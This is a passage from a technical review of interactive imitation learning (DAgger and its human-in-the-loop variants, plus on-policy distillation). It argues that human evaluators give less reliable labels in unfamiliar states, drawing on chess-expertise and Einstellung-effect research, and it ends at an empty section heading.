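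The specialist and the polymath then each advised 100 new learners, with a 25 per cent chance of giving advice at any point. Learners with the polymath improved faster and ended with higher scores. The specialist's advice helped only slightly, and after about 400 attempts its learners scored about the same as learners without a teacher. The specialist's own high score came from the states on its favourite route, but learners also needed advice in other states. In states it had never visited, its preferences were still the random numbers it had started with. If it always advised the action with the highest number, its advice in those states was arbitrary but the same every time, so its errors were systematic.

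The comparison has only one teacher of each kind and a very small task. But Cruz and colleagues varied the share of correct advice directly. When 75 per cent of the advice was correct, learners did not do significantly better than without advice, and more frequent advice slightly lowered their scores. At 95 per cent, they did about as well as with perfect advice. DAgger should tolerate more errors than this, because these learners carried out the advice and a wrong action often ended the attempt. When much of the advice was wrong, learners that ignored some of it did better.

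Language models that teach smaller models have a similar weakness. In *O$^2$PD* (2026), a teacher model solved 85.8 per cent of a set of mathematics problems on its own, and its student solved 73.8 per cent. When the teacher had to finish solutions the student had begun, its success rate fell, and fell further the more the student had written. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a marked decline in attempts that the student gets wrong, so it uses the teacher's labels only for the early part of those attempts. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a teacher's accuracy on its own can hide weaknesses in the states where it has to teach.

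Part of this decline occurs because a solution that has already gone wrong is harder for anyone to finish, whether or not the work is familiar. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) helps separate this cause from unfamiliarity by keeping the same teacher and changing which model produced the earlier steps. Students learned best when the teacher had produced those steps itself, and less well when a larger or stronger model had. A stronger model presumably makes fewer mistakes, so mistakes alone can't explain the difference, and the teacher seems less reliable when it continues work unlike its own. The stronger model's steps may also have been less like what the student would produce, which would make them less useful for training.

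One remedy in *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) is to train the teacher, before it starts teaching, on solutions that the student has begun.

### Correct labels that lead to a worse policy

Laskey and colleagues proved that DAgger can settle on the worse of two policies even when the supervisor makes no mistakes. Their example is a decision tree in which an agent goes left or right three times. The agent's model can represent only two policies, "always left" and "always right".

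At the top of the tree, the correct choice is left. On the left side of the tree, the two remaining choices should also be left, and on the right side they should both be right. An agent that chooses left at the top slips to the right side a quarter of the time. An agent that chooses right always ends up there. The cost of a policy is the number of choices on which it differs from the supervisor:

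- "Always left" makes no mistakes on the left side and two if it slips to the right side, so it averages 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.
- "Always right" makes one mistake at the top and none afterwards, so it averages 1.

"Always left" is therefore better, and the model learns it from demonstrations. Three-quarters of the supervisor's demonstrations go left, left, left, and the rest, after a slip, go left, right, right, for an average of 2.5 lefts and 0.5 rights per demonstration. The model picks the more common label, which is left with enough demonstrations.

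DAgger begins with a limited number of demonstrations. If more than three-quarters of them contain a slip, "right" labels outnumber "left" labels and the first policy is "always right". The agent then goes to the right side in every run, and the supervisor correctly labels each run left, right, right. Every run adds two rights and one left to the data, so the majority for the worse policy keeps growing, however many runs are labelled. The chance of starting this way is 25 per cent with one demonstration and about 0.04 per cent with ten, and it never reaches zero.

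This does not contradict DAgger's guarantee, which compares the learner with the best available policy for the states it met in training. On the right side of the tree, "always right" makes one mistake per run, fewer than the two that "always left" would make. Laskey and colleagues give the example of a racing car that takes a muddy track at a fork instead of the paved road. The supervisor marks the turn as wrong but agrees with nearly all the steering that follows. If every label counts equally, a car on the wrong road seems to drive almost perfectly.

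In another of their simulations, DAgger failed even without an unlucky start. A robot had to move across a flat surface to a target within 35 steps. In a corner beyond the target, the robot became four times heavier. The supervisor used the best steering rule for each region, but the learner could represent only one linear rule. The supervisor's demonstrations stayed out of the corner, and a robot trained on them eventually matched the supervisor. DAgger's early policies steered the robot into the corner, which added correct labels for steering the heavier robot to the training data. The learner then had to fit one rule to both regions, and its policy did not match the supervisor's performance.

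The usual reply is that these failures come from the model, not the labels. A model that could take its position into account would learn to go left at the top of the tree and right on the right side, so the labels would no longer conflict. Laskey and colleagues' grid simulation supported this. With decision trees up to 100 levels deep, DAgger and demonstrations both reached the supervisor's performance at the same rate. With a simple linear model, neither reached it, though DAgger came closer.

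With a simple model, DAgger did worse than demonstrations at steering the robot but better on the grid. The likely reason is that the grid robot moved in an unintended direction 16 per cent of the time, so even a good policy kept landing in unplanned squares and needed labels for them. Once the steering robot could steer, it didn't need to enter the far corner, so what it had learned there was useless.

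A flexible model will learn a systematic mistake in the labels as readily as a correct answer, but it can confine the mistake to the states where the evaluator made it. A simple model that fits one rule to every state may extend the mistake from unfamiliar states to familiar ones. Flexible models may need more data, though.

Another remedy is to weight mistakes by their consequences. Ross and Bagnell's AggreVaTe method trains the learner on the loss expected over the rest of the task if the expert takes over after a given action. The wrong turn at the fork would count far more than a slightly wrong steering angle later. But someone has to supply those losses, and an evaluator who doesn't know the right action in an unfamiliar state is unlikely to know how much loss each wrong one would lead to. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) describes an approach for learners that can't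 fully copy the expert. It starts their practice runs from states in the expert's demonstrations, which keeps them closer to the states that matter.

### When labels on the agent's own states are worth collecting

The risk of bad labels is worth taking only if good labels would help the agent. Foster and colleagues proved that good labels bring no general improvement over demonstrations when the learner can represent the expert's policy. Their proof uses a task with only two states and two actions. Under any training method, the learner's shortfall on this task is at least proportional to T divided by the number of training runs, even though a single mistake lowers the total reward by at most 1.

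They also constructed tasks in which asking the expert helps greatly. In one, the expert's first move follows a complicated rule that takes many demonstrations to learn, but a wrong first move is easy to correct at the second step. A learner that can ask for labels only needs to learn the correction. In another, the expert's action in one state would reveal which policy the expert is following, but the expert never goes there. A learner that visits that state and asks for a label finds the right policy almost at once. The benefit in these tasks comes from labels given after a mistake or in a state the expert never visits, and a human expert may have little experience of either.

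These results assume the expert makes no mistakes. If demonstrations contain random slips, labels have an advantage, because a slip in a demonstration changes every state that follows, while the agent never carries out a wrong label. With a 5 per cent chance of a slip at each step, only about 0.6 per cent of 100-step demonstrations are free of slips. Sriraman and colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task, while the number of labelled runs needed grows far more slowly.

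In one of their tests, a student model had to add 31 numbers step by step, and its teacher had a 20 per cent chance of error at each step. The student learned nothing from cloning the teacher, even after more than a million interactions, but reached perfect accuracy with their method. Ordinary training on the student's own attempts also failed. It chose the student's steps partly at random, which added errors to the attempts, whereas their method always used the student's most probable step. The mathematical advantage also assumes that the teacher errs no more often in the student's states than in its own, which may not be true of people.

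The comparison also depends on whether one counts whole runs, as Foster and colleagues do, or individual states, as Li and Zhang (2024) do in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*. In Li and Zhang's method, Stagger, the expert labels one state from each run and the agent updates its policy before the next run. If a label costs C times as much as one demonstrated step, Stagger has a better guarantee than cloning as long as C is well below R/u, where R is the largest possible total penalty for a run. In a 100-step task where R is 100 and u is 5, the advantage disappears once a label costs about 20 times as much as a demonstrated step. On several of four simulated robot-control tasks, Stagger did as well as cloning or better with half as many labels.

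Li and Zhang also combined the two sources in a method called Warm-Stagger, which learns from demonstrations first and asks for labels afterwards. They illustrate its advantage with a car driving along the edge of a cliff. Any wrong action on the edge sends the car over. Even the expert sometimes drifts onto a safe slope and has to steer back. A wrong action on the slope takes the car to a rest area, where it stays for the rest of the run unless it has learned how to leave.

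The expert never ends up in the rest area, so demonstrations don't show how to leave it. In a simulation with 200 states on the edge and 1,000 on the slope, cloning performed poorly even after the demonstrations had covered 80 per cent of the slope. Stagger on its own learned slowly because its early policies kept driving off the cliff. Warm-Stagger learned the edge from demonstrations and then needed only a few labels to learn how to leave the rest area.

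The expert in this example always gives the right answer. A human driver who had never been in the rest area might not, and with so few labels there, random errors would be unlikely to average out. If the driver pointed to the wrong exit every time, the car would stay stuck no matter how good the demonstrations were.

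## Changing when and how the human is asked

Researchers have tried to get better answers from the same evaluators by changing when they are asked, how much control they have and what they can see. Each method removes only some causes of error.

Some researchers used a computer program, to which no state is unfamiliar, as the supervisor. Their tests show how well a robot learns from good answers, but finding out whether people give such answers requires tests with people.

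### Letting the person decide when to take over

In the common variant of DAgger where a human expert takes some of the actions, the computer makes a weighted random choice at every step between carrying out the expert's command and the learner's. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that a driver then feels the car respond late or not at all, and may overcorrect. Their method, human-gated DAgger, gives the person full control for as long as they want it.

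1. The driver demonstrates the task, and the computer trains a first policy by behaviour cloning.
2. The policy drives until the driver sees it getting into an unsafe situation and takes over.
3. The driver brings the car back to safety and then returns control. The computer records the driver's actions only during this recovery.
4. The computer adds the recoveries to the earlier data and retrains the policy, and the process repeats from step 2.

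Kelly and colleagues tested this with human drivers on a two-lane road, where the car had to weave between stationary vehicles. The final test used a real car with a simulated road and obstacles. Over roughly a kilometre of driving each, the cloned policy left the road six times and collided once, the DAgger policy left the road once and collided once, and the human-gated policy did neither. The researchers say this is too little data for firm conclusions.

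In simulation, the DAgger policy became unstable in the later training rounds, as the chance that the car was following the driver's command at any moment fell from 85 to about 44 per cent. Kelly and colleagues suspect that this made the drivers' labels worse, but did not check. They also warn that their own method is unsuitable where a person can't quickly recognise and react to danger, which rules out many unfamiliar states.

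Human-gated DAgger discards everything that happens while the driver does nothing. Spencer and colleagues use that part too. In Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), the driver's silence means that the robot's behaviour is good enough, even if the driver would have done something else. The robot learns a score Q(s, a) for how bad action a is in state s, and always picks the action with the lowest score. With B as the limit of what is acceptable, the human's behaviour sets three constraints:

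- While the human lets the robot carry on, Q(s, a) ≤ B for the robot's actions.
- Just before a takeover, Q(s, a) > B for the robot's actions.
- During a takeover, Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′), where a is the human's action and a′ is any other action.

Training penalises the robot for breaking a constraint, and the penalty grows with the size of the violation. The constraint on the moments before a takeover trains the robot to avoid situations where a human has to take over. Spencer and colleagues show that a robot trained only on recoveries can copy them perfectly and still keep getting into situations that require them.

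A simulated model car learned faster with EIL than with human-gated DAgger when a program acted as the expert. When a human supervised the real model car on a sharp right turn, the car needed more steps of human control to learn to avoid collisions with EIL (311) than with human-gated DAgger (223). But it drove more smoothly after EIL, with a jerkiness score of 0.0135 compared with 0.0217. The human's own driving scored 0.0114.

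Treating inaction as approval is risky in unfamiliar states, where an evaluator may not intervene because they don't see the problem. If they miss a mistake under human-gated DAgger, the learner only loses a chance to be corrected, whereas EIL records the mistake as acceptable behaviour. Even in the easy shape-sorting task studied by Wang and colleagues, people often let a poorly performing robot's mistakes pass.

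The timing of takeovers causes a similar problem. Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. But Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to wait until a robot has stopped making progress. If a robot is stuck for 40 steps before anyone takes over, EIL with the same setting would count the first 25 as good enough.

Spencer and colleagues also tested an inconsistent expert, a program that often gave very different scores to similar-looking moments in a racing game. Both EIL and human-gated DAgger learned quickly at first but then stopped improving. The researchers think a novice human might have a similar effect.

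### Letting the robot request help

A person who decides when to step in has to watch the robot all the time, which is impractical for someone supervising many robots. Kelly and colleagues' study suggested that software could do some of this watching. The researchers trained several networks to drive and measured how much the networks' commands disagreed in a given state. They then set a limit based on the disagreement at the moments when drivers had taken over. In simulation, cars that started in states above this limit had about 12 times as many collisions per metre as cars that started below it.

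SafeDAgger, an earlier system that Hoque and colleagues describe and build on, trains a classifier to predict whether the robot's action would differ from the human's by more than a set amount. When it predicts a larger difference, the human takes control until the predicted difference is small enough. This can make control switch back and forth, and a wrong prediction can end a takeover too early.

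LazyDAgger, by Hoque and colleagues, uses two thresholds. The human takes control when the predicted difference between the human's action and the robot's rises above a higher threshold, β_H. The robot gets control back only when the difference falls below a lower one, β_R. The gap between the thresholds avoids constant switching. The lower threshold needs no prediction, because while the human is in control, the software can compare what the human is doing with what the robot would have done. During takeovers in training, the system adds small random disturbances to the human's actions so that it records a wider range of states.

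Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the supervisor as

burden = L × number of switches + number of human actions,

where L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. Each takeover involves two switches. Ten takeovers of two actions each therefore cost 20L + 20, while two takeovers of ten actions each cost only 4L + 20. On three simulated walking robots, with programs as supervisors, LazyDAgger reduced the number of switches by 46 to 79 per cent compared with SafeDAgger.

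They also tested the rules for switching control on a real robot that had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align it and fold it into a triangle. A human supervisor clicked on a screen to choose where to grip the cloth and how to pull it. The robot did not learn during this test. Each system had ten trials.

| | Cloning, no help | SafeDAgger's rule | LazyDAgger's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes out of 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
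| Switches of control | – | 53 | 21 |
| Human actions | – | 34 | 43 |
| Robot actions | 119 | 108 | 47 |

LazyDAgger's rule worked much better, partly because the human took 48 per cent of the actions, compared with 24 per cent under SafeDAgger's rule. In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the system did not ask for help even though the robot's action was far from what the human would have done.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) argues that a difference between actions is a poor measure of danger. A gripper moving through empty space can safely take many paths, but one lowering a ring onto a peg has little room for error. The system asks for help when a state is either novel or risky. It measures novelty by training several versions of the policy on different samples of the human's data and checking how much they disagree. It measures risk with a network that estimates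 how likely the robot is to finish the task from that state. The user sets a budget, such as 1 per cent of all steps, and the system chooses its thresholds to match.

A human controlled a simulated robot arm by keyboard during training. After training with ThriftyDAgger, the robot put the ring on the peg without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for human-gated DAgger, 48 for LazyDAgger and 24 for SafeDAgger. ThriftyDAgger's lead may partly come from having more human data, since people took about 44 actions per successful training run, versus 20 under human-gated DAgger.

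In a separate study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, they played a memory card game until a robot requested help, and the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average. When the same people had no card game, watched all three robots and decided for themselves when to step in, the robots completed 5.1. Choosing when to intervene is therefore demanding in itself, at least with several robots to watch.

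### Requests in states that are new to the human

When a person is asked for help because a state is novel, their judgement may be at its least reliable. A state is usually classed as novel because the human's own runs never reached it. In the ThriftyDAgger paper, Hoque and colleagues warn that people's feedback may be unreliable in such states.

Their system reduces this problem by letting the human take control instead of asking for a label. But taking control doesn't make the state familiar. In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, people's corrections were worse than their demonstrations.

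Whether a request is worthwhile depends on how the human compares with the robot in that state:

gain from asking = p_human(s) − p_robot(s),

where each p is the probability of acting well in state s. Novelty suggests that p_robot is low, but gives no direct information about p_human. Suppose that in ordinary states the human acts well 95 per cent of the time and the robot 90 per cent, for a gain of 5 points. In a novel state, the robot's figure might fall to 30 per cent. If the human's falls to 50 per cent, the gain is 20 points, and asking is more useful than before even though the human has become much less reliable. If the human's figure falls to 25 per cent, the request makes things worse.

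In the ring task, asking the human in novel states seems to have been worthwhile. Without the novelty test, the robot's success fell from 73 to 49 out of 100, although the human still took about 35 actions per successful training run. But the software judged novelty against only 30 recorded demonstrations. A ring lying at an odd angle might be missing from those recordings but still be easy for anyone who has picked up a ring before. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen in states that were also new to the person.

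Requests based on risk avoid some of this difficulty. Lowering the ring onto the peg is risky for the robot, but the human does it in every successful demonstration. But a robot wedged in a strange position can also count as risky, and the human may have no more experience of that than the robot.

LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger both return control to the robot only when its proposed action is close to the human's. If the human is wrong in an unfamiliar state and the robot is right, the robot doesn't get control back, and the system stores the human's mistakes as training data. None of these systems estimates how much experience the human has with the current state.

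### Adding small disturbances to demonstrations

A skilled demonstrator rarely makes mistakes and so rarely shows how to recover from them. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) solves this by adding small random errors to the person's commands during a demonstration. If the person steers straight, the robot may drift slightly to the left, and the person has to bring it back. The person stays in control and never has to imagine what an action would do.

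The disturbances should resemble the mistakes that the trained robot will make. DART estimates them in steps:

1. The person gives some demonstrations without disturbances, and the computer trains a first policy.
2. The computer compares the policy's commands with the person's in the demonstrated states. This shows how large the errors are and in which directions they occur.
3. The computer generates random disturbances with the same pattern and scales them to the error it expects from the final robot.
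4. The person gives more demonstrations with these disturbances, and the computer trains a new policy on everything.

The disturbances are mostly in the same direction as the robot's errors. For example, when the researchers taught a robot to make a bed, the method added more noise along the horizontal direction of the bed, where the position of the sheet's edge varied most.

A worst-case bound shows why this helps. If each step's error lies between 0 and 1, the robot's total error over T steps on its own runs differs from its error on the demonstrated runs by at most

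T × √(D/2),

where D measures how different the two sets of runs are. A demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same state never produces the robot's mistakes, so D is infinite and the bound gives no protection. With random disturbances of the kind used in DART, every action has some chance of occurring, and D becomes finite. The proof assumes that the disturbances don't change how the demonstrator acts, which Laskey and colleagues admit may be untrue of people.

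When a program gave the demonstrations, DART performed as well as DAgger on four simulated walking bodies. On the most complicated, a humanoid, DART's disturbances lowered the demonstrator's score by only 5 per cent, while the policies DAgger ran during training scored over 80 per cent below the demonstrator.

Four people with robotics experience then taught a real robot to push groceries aside and reach a bottle of mustard. Each gave 10 ordinary demonstrations, followed by 30 more with each method being compared. The trained robots succeeded 79 per cent of the time with DART and 49 per cent with cloning. When the researchers doubled the variance of the disturbances, the success rate was 72 per cent. They think the larger disturbances may have been too much for the demonstrators.

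Laskey, Lee and Goldberg (2017), in an article also titled *DART*, explain that people can normally cope with small disturbances to what they are already doing. The method therefore gives the demonstrator practice in states just outside their usual ones. It does not cover states far from a good run, such as where a robot ends up after 29 steps in the wrong direction, because the person corrects each small error before it can grow.

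### Treating takeovers as hints

The methods described so far train the robot to copy what the human does during a takeover. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrections were often poor, so their method, Q-OIL, uses takeovers only as hints about what to try. The robot learns by trial and error from a reward for completing the task, plus a small bonus for the actions a human took during a takeover. The bonus makes the robot explore similar actions, but if these don't lead to success, the task reward can eventually outweigh the bonus.

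A simple bonus could teach the robot to get into trouble. Trial-and-error learning usually relies on a value function, or *critic*, which estimates future reward and passes the value of later rewards back to the actions that led to them. If the robot gets stuck and a human then takes over, the critic would credit some of the bonus to the action that got it stuck.

Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. They learn towards these targets:

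task critic: r + γQ_task(s′, a′)

optimistic critic: r + bonus + γQ_task(s′, a′)

Here r is the task reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the robot's next action, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The robot chooses actions to which the optimistic critic gives high values. But both critics use the task critic's value for the next state and action, and the task critic is trained without the bonus.

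Suppose the bonus is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and the human takes over one step after the robot gets stuck. A single critic would add 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the value of getting stuck. With two critics, only the human's action gets the extra 0.5. In tests with a simulated human, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but a single-critic version failed when the bonus was large.

The robot also copies the human's corrections to a small degree, which speeds up early learning. As the robot improves, people take over less often, and the bonus affects a shrinking share of its training data.

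Teegavarapu and colleagues first tested Q-OIL with a program that tended to step in when progress stalled, acted with a half-trained policy and, unlike most simulated supervisors, made mistakes. When four people then supervised simulated robots on two tasks, Q-OIL did better than all five rival methods, including human-gated DAgger. On a real robot arm with one human supervisor, it raised success by 10 to 50 per cent across three tasks and needed almost 30 per cent less human effort. A two-armed robot using Q-OIL with human takeovers put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50 per cent of attempts, while the best rival method never succeeded.

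Q-OIL can tolerate poor corrections because it also learns from the reward for finishing the task. An evaluator can easily check whether the bottle is in the pocket, even if they couldn't have put it there with the robot's arms. But if the evaluator also has to judge whether the result is good and gets that wrong, the reward will reinforce the mistake.

### Showing the robot's plan in advance

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PHIL, a system that shows an operator the robot's planned movements so that they don't have to guess what it will do next. The operator wears a headset that displays the gripper's planned path for the next 1.5 seconds as coloured points in the room. The display updates every half second. If the robot should pick up a carrot, for example, and the path leads away from it, the operator can take over before the robot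 makes the mistake.

While the operator is in control, the robot keeps planning and the headset keeps showing its plans. The operator returns control when a plan looks acceptable. PHIL treats the other plans from the takeover as rejected and pairs each with the movement that followed from the same position. The policy then learns to favour the actual movement over the rejected plan.

PHIL was tested with a human operator on four household tasks, such as folding a towel or putting a lemon in a drawer. With one type of policy, it succeeded in 70.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 44.0 per cent for human-gated DAgger. With another type, tested on three of the tasks, it succeeded in 76.9 per cent, compared with 57.8 per cent for human-gated DAgger.

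This comparison changed both the preview and the training method, so the researchers also tested them separately, using few initial demonstrations and five runs with corrections. The table shows average success over the four tasks, with 25 attempts at each.

| Corrections | Copying corrections | Preferring corrections to rejected plans |
|---|---|---|
| Without preview | 37% | 31% |
| With preview | 40% | 54% |
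| Mixture of both | 52% | 12% |

The preview made little difference when the robot only copied the corrections. It helped much more when the robot also learned from the rejected plans. But copying a mixture of corrections made with and without the preview worked almost as well, at 52 per cent against 54. A policy that copies may need both early corrections, which help the robot avoid trouble, and later ones, which show it how to recover. Jiang and colleagues don't explain why the mixture worked so badly with their own training method.

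PHIL also treats a plan as rejected if the operator stays in control, but an operator concentrating on a difficult grip may not have looked at the plan.

The preview helps people judge what the robot is about to do, but not what will happen as a result. For example, a path to the carrot doesn't show whether the carrot will slip out of the gripper. The line that Ross and colleagues drew on their drone's camera image had a similar limit.

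### Asking about imagined behaviour

An evaluator who judges only what an agent actually does may never see a dangerous state until the agent reaches it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, have the computer invent behaviour for the evaluator to judge. Their method, ReQueST, first learns from recorded runs how the world responds to actions. It then generates imaginary runs, and the evaluator marks each step as good, neutral or unsafe. From these answers, several networks learn to predict the evaluator's judgements. The method looks for four kinds of behaviour:

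- behaviour on which the networks disagree, because an answer there is likely to teach them something
- behaviour they predict to be very good, to find cases where they wrongly reward something bad
- behaviour they predict to be very bad, to learn about danger
- behaviour unlike anything the evaluator has judged so far

The computer searches for a run τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J measures how well the run fits one of these aims, p is how likely the run is in the learned model of the world, and λ sets the balance between them. With a low λ, the questions may be informative but bizarre. With a high one, they are realistic but may miss the unusual cases that matter most.

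Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST only with simulated evaluators that knew the correct answers. In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a square and avoid a trap near the opposite corner. During training it started close to the goal and rarely went near the trap, but in the final test it started close to the trap. Methods limited to questions about the agent's real behaviour never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. ReQueST allowed questions about any position, and its agent never entered the trap.

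The best balance between informative and realistic questions depended on the task. The trap task required unrealistic questions, because a realistic run from the starting point used in training would not reach the trap. In a car-racing game, realistic questions worked best. Reddy and colleagues note that people may find it hard to understand and label behaviour that is far from normal. ReQueST may therefore show people states they know little about, as requests based on novelty may. People also can't take control to see what an action would do.

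*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) describes a follow-up that used human feedback in a 3D simulated world. The agent committed about a tenth as many unsafe acts as is typical in reinforcement learning. The method still assumes that people can recognise unsafe or nearly unsafe states. This is reasonable when the danger is visible, since someone who has never driven off a cliff can still see in an imagined video that a car is about to do so. The assumption is less reasonable for dangers that look harmless to anyone without the relevant experience, such as ice that could be mistaken for a wet road.

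## How experts perform on unfamiliar cases

A driver who has skidded on ice before may notice a dangerous stretch of road that looks only wet to someone else. Psychologists explain this kind of skilled judgement as recognition, meaning that the driver has met similar cases and remembers how they turned out. If they are right, experts should judge less well when a case resembles nothing they remember or reminds them of the wrong case. Researchers have tested this mainly on chess players and airline pilots.

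### How experts recognise a case

In the 1940s the psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess grandmasters quickly picked out the most promising moves, while mediocre players often never considered them. William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed in 1973 that strong players recognise familiar groups of pieces, known as *chunks*. They estimated that a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns, which take about ten years of serious play to learn.

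In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) both accept Simon's account of intuition, in which a cue in the situation brings stored information to mind, and that information contains the answer. They had expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement and Klein had studied the successes of experienced professionals.

Klein's early research was on the commanders of firefighting crews, who have no time to draw up a list of options. He found that they usually considered only one:

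1. The commander recognises the kind of fire, and a plausible action comes to mind.
2. The commander imagines carrying it out in this particular building.
3. If it seems likely to work, the commander gives the order. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it.
4. If no adjustment helps, the commander moves on to the next most plausible action and imagines that one.

An expert facing an unfamiliar case may think of no action, or of one from a case that only looks similar. The expert may also imagine the wrong outcome, because people use the same experience to imagine outcomes as they do to think of actions. Someone giving retrospective labels to a robot depends heavily on both thinking of actions and imagining their outcomes.

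Experts often can't name the cues they use. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they could not explain how. When researchers took them through particular cases, the nurses described a range of signs, some of them not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who had only worked with adults would have read them backwards every time. An evaluator may make a similar systematic error in a situation that looks familiar but works differently.

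### When the patterns are missing

In the standard test of chess memory, a person looks at a position for five seconds and then rebuilds it on an empty board. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* sums up several decades of results. Experts rebuild positions from real games very accurately and do far better than novices. When the pieces are on random squares, experts lose almost all their advantage. Chase and Simon took this as evidence that masters have a large store of chess patterns rather than an unusually good general memory.

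Fernand Gobet and Simon pooled many such experiments in 1996 and found that experts keep a small but reliable advantage even on random boards, probably because a few familiar groups of pieces turn up by chance and experts notice them. In 2017, Giovanni Sala and Gobet found the same in other fields, using 45 studies with 1,401 participants. In some of the studies, programmers had to remember shuffled lines of a program, or taxi drivers had to remember shuffled street names. For programming, the correlation between skill and recall was 0.36, so skill accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in recall. For music it was 0.69, probably because shuffled notes keep more of their usual structure than shuffled chess pieces do.

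A random board is a more extreme case than most evaluators will meet. The same physics applies to a robot arm wedged in a corner as to one in the open, and a software agent that has spent 29 turns looking for a bug is still working with ordinary files and commands. These situations are mostly familiar parts in an unusual arrangement, so an expert should keep more of an advantage in them than on a random board. Recall is also only part of judgement, since a player who can't remember a strange position may still work out a good move while looking at it.

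Chess players who specialise in particular openings offer a more realistic test. An opening is a standard sequence of first moves, and each leads to its own typical positions. *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009) describes experiments in which expert players of similar strength, who specialised in different openings, recalled positions and solved problems from their own openings and from others. In their own openings, they performed at about the level of players one standard deviation above them in general skill.

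On the usual chess rating scale, one standard deviation is about 200 points. If d is the difference between two players' ratings, the stronger player's average score per game should be

score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A difference of 200 points gives 0.76. Familiarity with the type of position was therefore worth about as much as the gap between two players when one of them takes three-quarters of the points.

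The positions from other openings were only moderately unfamiliar, since they were ordinary chess positions and an expert would probably have seen some like them. Even so, the players also searched differently in these positions, considering more moves but looking less far ahead along each one than they did in their own openings.

These results suggest that a slightly weaker performer who knows a type of state can judge it as well as a stronger one who doesn't, which matters when choosing evaluators. Similarly, the best performer in the table-wiping experiment by Cruz and colleagues was not the best teacher.

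### When a familiar answer hides a better one

A case can also look familiar but call for an unfamiliar response. Psychologists call the mistake of sticking with the familiar response the *Einstellung effect*. *Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) traces it to experiments that Abraham Luchins published in 1942. Luchins asked people to measure out water using jugs of different sizes. The same long method solved the first five problems. It also solved the next two, but over 80 per cent of people missed a much simpler solution to these. The following problem had only the simple solution. Of the people who had practised the long method, 64 per cent failed to solve it, compared with 5 per cent of a group who had not.

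Pertti Saariluoma found the same effect in chess in 1990. He gave six players problems that contained a familiar winning method and a better but less familiar one. The better solution made up 11 per cent of their answers, and the familiar one 67 per cent. Six other players of similar strength saw the same positions with one piece moved so that the familiar method no longer worked. They found the better solution 69 per cent of the time, so it was not especially hard to find.

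An agent that used the players' most common answer as its label would have learned the best solution in the altered positions but the familiar one in the original positions, where players favoured it by about six to one. Asking more players of the same kind would not have helped, because errors of this sort are largely systematic.

Bilalić and colleagues found that when a chess problem contained a familiar solution, experts did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker did without it. That is a gap of 600 rating points, at which the stronger player would be expected to score 0.97 points per game. The researchers designed these problems to mislead, so the figure does not show how much worse experts do in unfamiliar positions generally.

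They also found that the effect became weaker as skill increased. Two lines of theory had made opposite predictions about this. Research on skill learning suggested that long practice makes responses automatic and so hard to suppress. Research on chunks suggested instead that practice teaches people to notice finer differences between positions, and so to see when a standard response doesn't fit. The results support the second view for the strongest players, though being an expert was not enough to avoid the effect.

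*The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) describes an experiment that recorded where expert chess players looked. The experts soon found a familiar checkmate in five moves and then looked for a faster one. They said they were searching for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the first solution, and they missed a checkmate in three. An evaluator could likewise believe they had considered an agent's unusual action fairly when they had mostly looked at evidence for the action they would have chosen.

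Sheridan and Reingold tested whether players also choose the familiar move when it is a bad one. Seventeen experts and 17 novices (club players without ratings) had up to three minutes to find the best move in each position. In one problem, a familiar attacking move was good but another move was better. Eight experts and eight novices chose the familiar move. In three other problems, the familiar move was a blunder. None of the experts chose it, and neither did most of the novices.

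The experts in this study were no less likely than the novices to choose the good but familiar move, which seems to conflict with Bilalić and colleagues' finding that stronger players resist it better. But this result comes from a single problem with 17 players in each group, and the earlier finding came from comparing experts of different strengths rather than experts with novices. The contrast between good moves and blunders is also less certain because the problem with the good familiar move always came before the other three, and players may have become more suspicious of obvious attacks as they went on.

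If the contrast holds for evaluators, experts will more often miss an improvement than approve a disastrous action. They might give a good robot a low rating for an efficient but unusual grip, yet still notice that their own usual grip would break the object. But the chess players had advantages that evaluators often lack. The position didn't change while they thought, every piece was visible, and they could work out what would happen after a blunder because they knew the rules perfectly.

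Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg changed the rules of bridge and had experts and novices play against a computer. Changes to the game's deep structure hurt the experts' play more than the novices', but the experts still played better. A larger decline therefore doesn't make an expert a worse choice than a novice. In another experiment, by Heiko Hecht and Dennis Proffitt, waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water surface in a tilted container. Bilalić and colleagues object that neither experiment tested people's real expertise, since altered bridge is a new game and serving drinks doesn't require judging angles. The objection is fair for chess masters, but evaluators of AI agents, like the bartenders, often have experience of something closely related to what they have to judge.

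### Emergencies in an unpractised form

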